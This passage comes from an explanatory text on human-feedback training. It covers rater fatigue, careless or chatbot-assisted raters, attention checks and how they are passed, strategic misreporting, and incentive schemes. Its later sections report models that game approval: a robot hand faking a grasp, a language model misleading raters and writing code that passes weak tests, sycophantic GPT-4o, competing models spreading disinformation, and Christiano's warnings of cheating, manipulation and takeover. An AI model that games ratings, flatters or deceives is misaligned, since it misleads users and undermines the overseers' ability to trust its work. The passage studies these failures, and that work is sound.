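The evidence on fatigue is weak. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, write that people began to show signs of fatigue after an hour of labelling, but they report no measure of it. Ten employees of a technology company judged chatbot conversations, for example on whether each message was clear and gave enough information. The participants did not compare outputs or give preferences. Each session lasted about 75 minutes but included only 50 minutes of labelling, so the hour must also cover training and questionnaires. Everyone completed more labels in the second 25 minutes than in the first, probably because of practice, and this increase in speed may have hidden some tiredness.

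The number of ratings a person can give in an hour also varies widely by task. A rater comparing robot clips at four seconds a query answers 900 queries in an hour. Lyu and colleagues' raters took about three minutes over each pair of chatbot answers, or about 20 pairs an hour. A limit that suits one task may be far too strict or too loose for the other.

Fatigue is easy to confuse with a shift in standards or with harder queries. Tired raters should become more erratic, while raters with rising standards should mark the same clip lower each time. If raters compare a system's early outputs in the morning and its improved outputs in the afternoon, they may be less consistent in the afternoon because they are tired or because the outputs are closer in quality. Repeating some of the morning's pairs in the afternoon would help separate these explanations, because lower consistency on the repeated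 pairs could not be due to the new pairs being harder.

### Remedies and their evidence

Shorter sessions may help, but none of the studies described here compared them with longer ones. A clearer screen may also make the work easier. Henley and Piorkowski's labelling tool showed definitions next to each question, blocked invalid answers and guided unsure raters through a series of yes-or-no questions. Participants reported less mental effort than with a spreadsheet and worked at about the same speed. The study did not measure whether their labels were more accurate.

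Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, proposed that people guiding an evolutionary search should compare two designs at a time instead of a whole screen. They considered the reduction in fatigue obvious and tested only how quickly the search improved, using a simulated user. On the harder problems, with 16 designs per generation, their method was clearly better only after about 40 generations, and they note that people usually stop after 10 to 20. The method also requires many more decisions, though easier ones, because a generation of 16 designs takes 16 comparisons.

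Giving raters some items twice can detect fatigue, though it does not prevent it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't just remember their answers. In their example, five raters give 10,000 ratings in total at 50 cents each, and 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 budget. Each rater then gets 100 repeats, enough to measure a consistency of 70 per cent to within about 9 percentage points.

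The suggestion that 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough for a reliable individual estimate seems optimistic. With 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. A rater who gives the same answer 70 per cent of the time in the long run has about a one in nine chance of doing so on 11 or fewer of 20 repeats, and a team that excluded everyone below 60 per cent would lose that rater by bad luck. When each person has few repeats, it is safer to use the repeats to assess the whole dataset or particular kinds of query than to judge individual raters.

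A program could also send queries to the least tired rater. In a thesis version of *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, a recommender system ranks raters by past accuracy, mood and fatigue. It reduced labelling errors in tests on five datasets, including handwritten digits and wine quality. But the raters were simulated, and fatigue was assumed to lower their performance by 2 or 4 per cent. The tests show that the system can use data on mood and fatigue when it is available, but not how quickly real people tire or how a company would collect that data.

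None of these studies measured how fatigue affects people who compare outputs to train a reward model, although the experiment would be cheap. Raters could judge pairs from an earlier day again, some at the start of a long session and some at the end. The researchers would have to assign pairs to the start or end at random, so that the difficult ones were not concentrated at the end. Detecting a fall in retest consistency from 75 to 65 per cent would take about 330 repeats at each point. At three minutes a pair and the 16 dollars an hour that Lyu and colleagues paid, the 660 repeats would cost about 530 dollars.

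## Raters and learners that game the rating

Raters may click without reading the answers because they are tired or because they are paid per rating. Others read carefully but misreport their preferences to try to influence the learner. Even if every rater is careful and honest, a learner can start getting higher ratings without doing better work.

### What careful rating costs the rater

The raters in Lyu and colleagues' study earned 16 dollars an hour and spent three minutes on each pair, which works out to 80 cents a pair. If a platform paid that rate per pair, a careful rater would still earn 16 dollars an hour, but one who clicked every ten seconds would earn 288 dollars. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush, but it doesn't give raters a reason to read closely either.

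Raters who click at random mostly waste money. If a fifth of the labels are random, a tenth are wrong, and the reward model needs about 1.6 times as many labels to learn the same thing. Raters who always pick the longer answer work just as quickly but do more harm, because the reward model learns to prefer long answers.

A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. The labels then look careful, but the team has paid a person for a judgment it could have bought from the chatbot for far less. Raters who use the same chatbot also repeat its mistakes, so a majority vote won't remove them.

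Early estimates of such AI use were high. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of them had used a language model. In a follow-up published in 2025, the figure was about 30 per cent, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made it harder to copy text. In 2025, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and A. J. Alvero reported that 34 per cent of survey participants on the platform Prolific said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

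All these figures come from writing tasks. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less to gain from using a chatbot. But a click leaves no text for a detector to check, so the rate of chatbot use for preference labels could be higher or lower.

### Checks and ways around them

The usual defence is to mix in some queries with known answers. Suppose raters must get at least eight out of ten of these right. Someone who clicks at random passes about 5 per cent of the time, and a careful rater with a reliability of 0.9 passes 93 per cent of the time.

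Such checks deter careless clicking only if failing them is expensive. If raters earn 80 cents a pair, one who clicks after ten seconds instead of judging carefully saves about 76 cents' worth of time. If one query in 20 is a check, and clicking at random raises the chance of failing it from 10 to 50 per cent, the fine for each failure must be about 38 dollars to cancel that saving. A careful rater would then lose an average of 19 cents a pair to honest mistakes, almost a quarter of the pay. Judging raters on many checks together is fairer than fining them for each failure.

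AI tools weaken these checks because a chatbot can often answer them correctly. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in online surveys and passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks.

Known answers and repeated items are also impractical for ordinary chatbot users, who ask their own questions and have no obligation to answer anything twice. ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, so that the gap in quality works as a hidden check. If $\mu$ is the share of pairs in which people in general prefer the stronger model's response, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

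$$\frac{1}{2}+\eta\left(\mu-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.8. A fully attentive user ($\eta=1$) picks the stronger model 80 per cent of the time, and a random clicker ($\eta=0$) picks it 50 per cent of the time. Someone who picks it 65 per cent of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. The program alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users, much as the Dawid-Skene method alternates between estimating answers and estimating reliabilities. Engineers then discard the labels of the least attentive users.

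Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who labelled 50 pairs each. A reward model supplied the attentive answers and a coin toss the careless ones. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version in all four main tests, by between 1 and 6 percentage points. The size of the quality gap mattered:

| How often the stronger model wins | Win rate with all labels | After filtering by estimated attentiveness | After filtering by true attentiveness |
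| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

If there is no gap in quality between the responses, attentive and careless users choose alike, so the filter cannot tell them apart. A very large gap makes careless users easy to spot, but Cai and Li warn that very weak responses are poor training material.

The method can mistake honest disagreement for carelessness. As Cai and Li note, a fully attentive user who prefers the stronger model 60 per cent of the time gives the same pattern of answers as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 who would prefer it every time. In their main analysis, they assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone. The method would then assign an attentiveness of zero to a person who likes the weaker model's plainer answers on half of their prompts. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for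 their prompts, but people who ask the same questions can still have different tastes.

Each kind of check has its own loopholes and its own honest victims:

| Check | How a careless rater can pass | Which honest rater can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known answers | Recognises reused or unusually easy questions and reads only those | Someone who disagrees with the official answer |
| Repeated items | Always follows the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer | Someone with a weak preference or a changed mind |
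| Hidden quality gap | Learns to recognise the stronger model's style | Someone who prefers the weaker model's style |

A rater who copies a good chatbot's choices could pass all three. Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive users with credits or badges, but users who now have no reason to cheat would then have an incentive to fake attentiveness.

### Raters who exaggerate to steer the result

Attention checks do not catch a rater who reads everything and then lies. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses raters who want to influence the finished learner. In its model, each rater's satisfaction with a response is a weighted sum of the response's features. Raters choose between pairs of responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but may answer as if their weights were different. An algorithm estimates everyone's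 weights and looks for the learner with the highest average satisfaction. A method is *strategyproof* if honest answers serve each rater best, whatever the others do.

In one of their examples there are two features, which could be brevity and warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both. Response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. The first rater can lie by claiming to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1:

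| | First rater, honest | First rater, lying | Second rater | Total if honest | Total if lying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Response B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When the raters answer honestly, the learner gives response A. When the first rater lies, the learner gives B, which raises that rater's real satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0. The lie would be hard to spot, because when two answers are equally brief and differ by one unit of warmth, the first rater only has to pick the warmer one 27 per cent of the time instead of 50.

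Protecting the worst-off rater does not remove the incentive to misreport. If the second rater gives both features a weight of 0.5, MaxMin-RLHF chooses A when everyone is honest, because A gives both raters 0.5. If the first rater claims to dislike warmth, A appears to give that rater nothing, so the method switches to B.

Raters can use similar tactics when a single reward model is trained on everyone's labels. The Borda count chose B in the earlier vote, but the 60 per cent who liked A best could make A win if just over a third of them ranked B below C.

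Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the honest raters have weak preferences, while the dishonest rater claims to prefer a feature nobody cares about as strongly as the system allows. If there are ten honest raters, each with a preference a tenth of the maximum strength, the dishonest rater can just outweigh all ten. This is a worst case, and lowering the maximum strength one person can claim would make it less severe.

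Completely removing raters' incentive to lie can also greatly reduce the group's satisfaction. The proof treats the choice of learner as an election. A classic theorem of voting theory shows that a deterministic voting rule that can elect at least three different options and never rewards lying must always follow the same voter. If that voter's favourite is everyone else's last choice, a group of $k$ raters gets only about $1/k$ of the satisfaction possible. Choosing by lottery does not avoid this loss in the worst case.

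Their alternative is less general because it assumes that the learner can adjust every feature independently, for example by becoming briefer without becoming colder. The algorithm estimates each rater's weights and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it considers all the medians that fit the labels and picks the learner that does best under the least favourable one.

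Suppose five raters give brevity weights of −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.3 and the median is 0.5, so both favour brief answers. If the first rater exaggerates and reports −3, the median stays at 0.5, but the average falls to −0.1 and a learner that uses it switches to long answers. If the weights were known exactly, no rater could gain by lying to a learner that uses the median. A small incentive to lie remains when the weights are estimated, because an error can push a weight across zero. Having each rater answer four times as many queries halves the limit on what a liar can gain, provided the queries cover every feature a lie could affect.

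The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel, even when they are telling the truth. In the Pell Grant example, most students have no use for information about the grant. The median weight on that information is −1, although the average is 3.2, so the method would leave it out. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible average satisfaction as raters and labels increase, but their proof relies on the median approaching the average. The median doesn't do so when preferences are as lopsided as these students', however many take part.

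Adding raters also increases the number of labels needed from each one. The upper limit on the method's shortfall includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels from each. If the number of raters doubles, each must give four times as many labels to keep that term constant, or eight times as many in total. All these results are theorems, with no experiments on people.

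Engineers can also test a training method by searching for the lie that would benefit a rater most. An and Du describe this approach for auctions run by neural networks. In the example with brevity and warmth, the search would find a possible gain of 0.25. But a weak search can miss the best lie and make a method look safer than it is.

### Rewarding honest answers

Some researchers use payments to discourage steering. A common design charges raters for any satisfaction their answers take away from the others. In the same example, an honest first rater pays nothing, because the second rater also likes A best. The lie lowers the second rater's satisfaction by 0.5, so the first rater pays 0.5 to gain 0.25. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical, because someone would have to convert satisfaction into money and collect it from the raters.

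A system can deter dishonest ratings without charging raters by changing each rater's influence over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan that averages raters' answers and gives more weight to those who have been most accurate. In a simple version, two raters start with equal weight, and each wrong answer halves a rater's weight. If a dishonest rater gives three wrong answers and the other gives none, the dishonest rater is left with 11 per cent of the total weight. The method works only if the system eventually learns which answers were accurate. It also assumes that raters want to influence the estimated reward, but they may care more about what the learner does.

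For queries that nobody can check, a platform can compare raters with each other, but simply paying them to agree discourages reports of rare problems. If 5 per cent of responses are flawed and careful raters judge each response correctly 90 per cent of the time, most apparent flaws are false alarms. A rater who sees a flaw should then expect another rater to report one only 36 per cent of the time, so the rater is more likely to be paid for calling the response sound.

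*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, treats each report as a forecast of what another rater will say. One version pays

$$1-(q-x)^2$$

where $q$ is the probability, given the rater's report, that the other rater says "flawed", and $x$ is 1 if the other rater does say so and 0 otherwise. Here $q$ is 0.36 after a report of "flawed" and 0.10 after a report of "sound". A rater who sees a flaw expects to earn 0.77 by reporting it and 0.71 by hiding it, provided that the other rater is honest.

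But if everyone says "sound" without reading, they all earn 0.99, more than the average of 0.89 for honest work. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy that pays raters for agreeing on the same response and subtracts how often they would agree on unrelated ones. Raters who always say "sound" agree completely in both cases and earn nothing. Honest raters agree 82 per cent of the time on the same response and 76 per cent on unrelated ones, so they earn 0.06.

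However, this rule would reward raters for copying from a chatbot. If all the raters copy the same chatbot, and it calls 14 per cent of responses flawed, the same share as honest raters do, they earn 0.24, four times what they would earn for honest work. Paying for agreement can therefore encourage the AI use that known-answer checks fail to catch.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks raters for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30 per cent say "flawed" but the typical prediction was 15 per cent, "flawed" scores $\log_2(30/15)=1$ point, while "sound" scores $\log_2(70/85)$, or about −0.28. The rule relies on raters treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who see a flaw predict more "flawed" answers than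 those who don't. Prelec proved that in a large group of people who start from the same beliefs, honesty is the best response if everyone else is honest.

People have responded to this kind of incentive. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Participants who were told that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity, calculated with the truth serum, admitted to more of these practices than those who weren't. The promise alone may have produced the effect, since few participants are likely to have worked out the formula. Admitting to questionable practices also differs from comparing chatbot answers, where the main problem may be lack of effort rather than reluctance to tell the truth.

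### Learners that win approval without doing better work

Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right, and raters approve of 90 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 66 per cent. If it learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve of 60 per cent of them, the rate rises to 78 per cent. To reach 78 per cent by giving more correct answers, it would have to get 80 questions right. The reward is the same either way, so training favours whichever change is easier to learn.

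OpenAI described an early case in 2017. Raters were teaching a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

Language models can mislead people in similar ways. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. After training on human approval, the model was no more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often. The model had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the raters' simple tests.

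User ratings can encourage flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too eager to please. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and said this might have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Small-scale trials with users had gone well, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

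IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip* describes a Stanford experiment in which language models competed for an audience's approval. In each round, the audience read two texts and picked a winner, and the models trained on the winning texts:

| Task | Gain in success | Increase in misleading content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling a product | 6.3% | 14% more deceptive claims |
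| Winning votes | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media posts | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the models had instructions to stick to the facts. The audience was another language model, GPT-4o mini, so the experiment shows what can happen when models compete for the approval of an easily misled judge, but not how much of this people would tolerate.

Asking raters for new labels during training corrects exploits they can see, such as the endless rallies of the Pong learner trained only on early labels. But if a false answer convinces most raters, asking more raters will only strengthen the reward for it.

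Giving raters better information can remove that reward, as the lines in the robot's scene did. The search results that helped raters in the study by Jain and colleagues might do the same, but that study did not train a learner on the ratings. Wen and colleagues' model learned to misuse evidence, so it would be safer to take evidence from a source the learner cannot influence.

A team can watch for the problem by including questions whose answers it knows but its raters do not. The most useful measure is the share of wrong answers that raters accept. With 400 wrong answers at each check, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the rise from 30 to 60 per cent in the chatbot example. The team needs to keep these questions out of the learner's training, because otherwise the learner could get them right without improving elsewhere.

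Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 study, now gives a much broader warning. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises his argument that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. If graders catch four cheats in five, training discourages those four and rewards the fifth. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* reports he also worries that a model may come to treat the people who impose restrictions as obstacles.

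Christiano stressed that he had no quantitative model behind the estimate. He also told reporters before the lectures that learning from human feedback "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

Some recent measurements are more encouraging. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1 per cent, and several other companies' models exceeded 10 per cent. Even the low rates matter for agents that work all day, because 1,000 similar situations would produce about 8 and 41 cases of cheating respectively. The benchmark also counts only cheating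 that its designers can recognise, whereas a rater who cannot tell that an answer is wrong will record it as a success.
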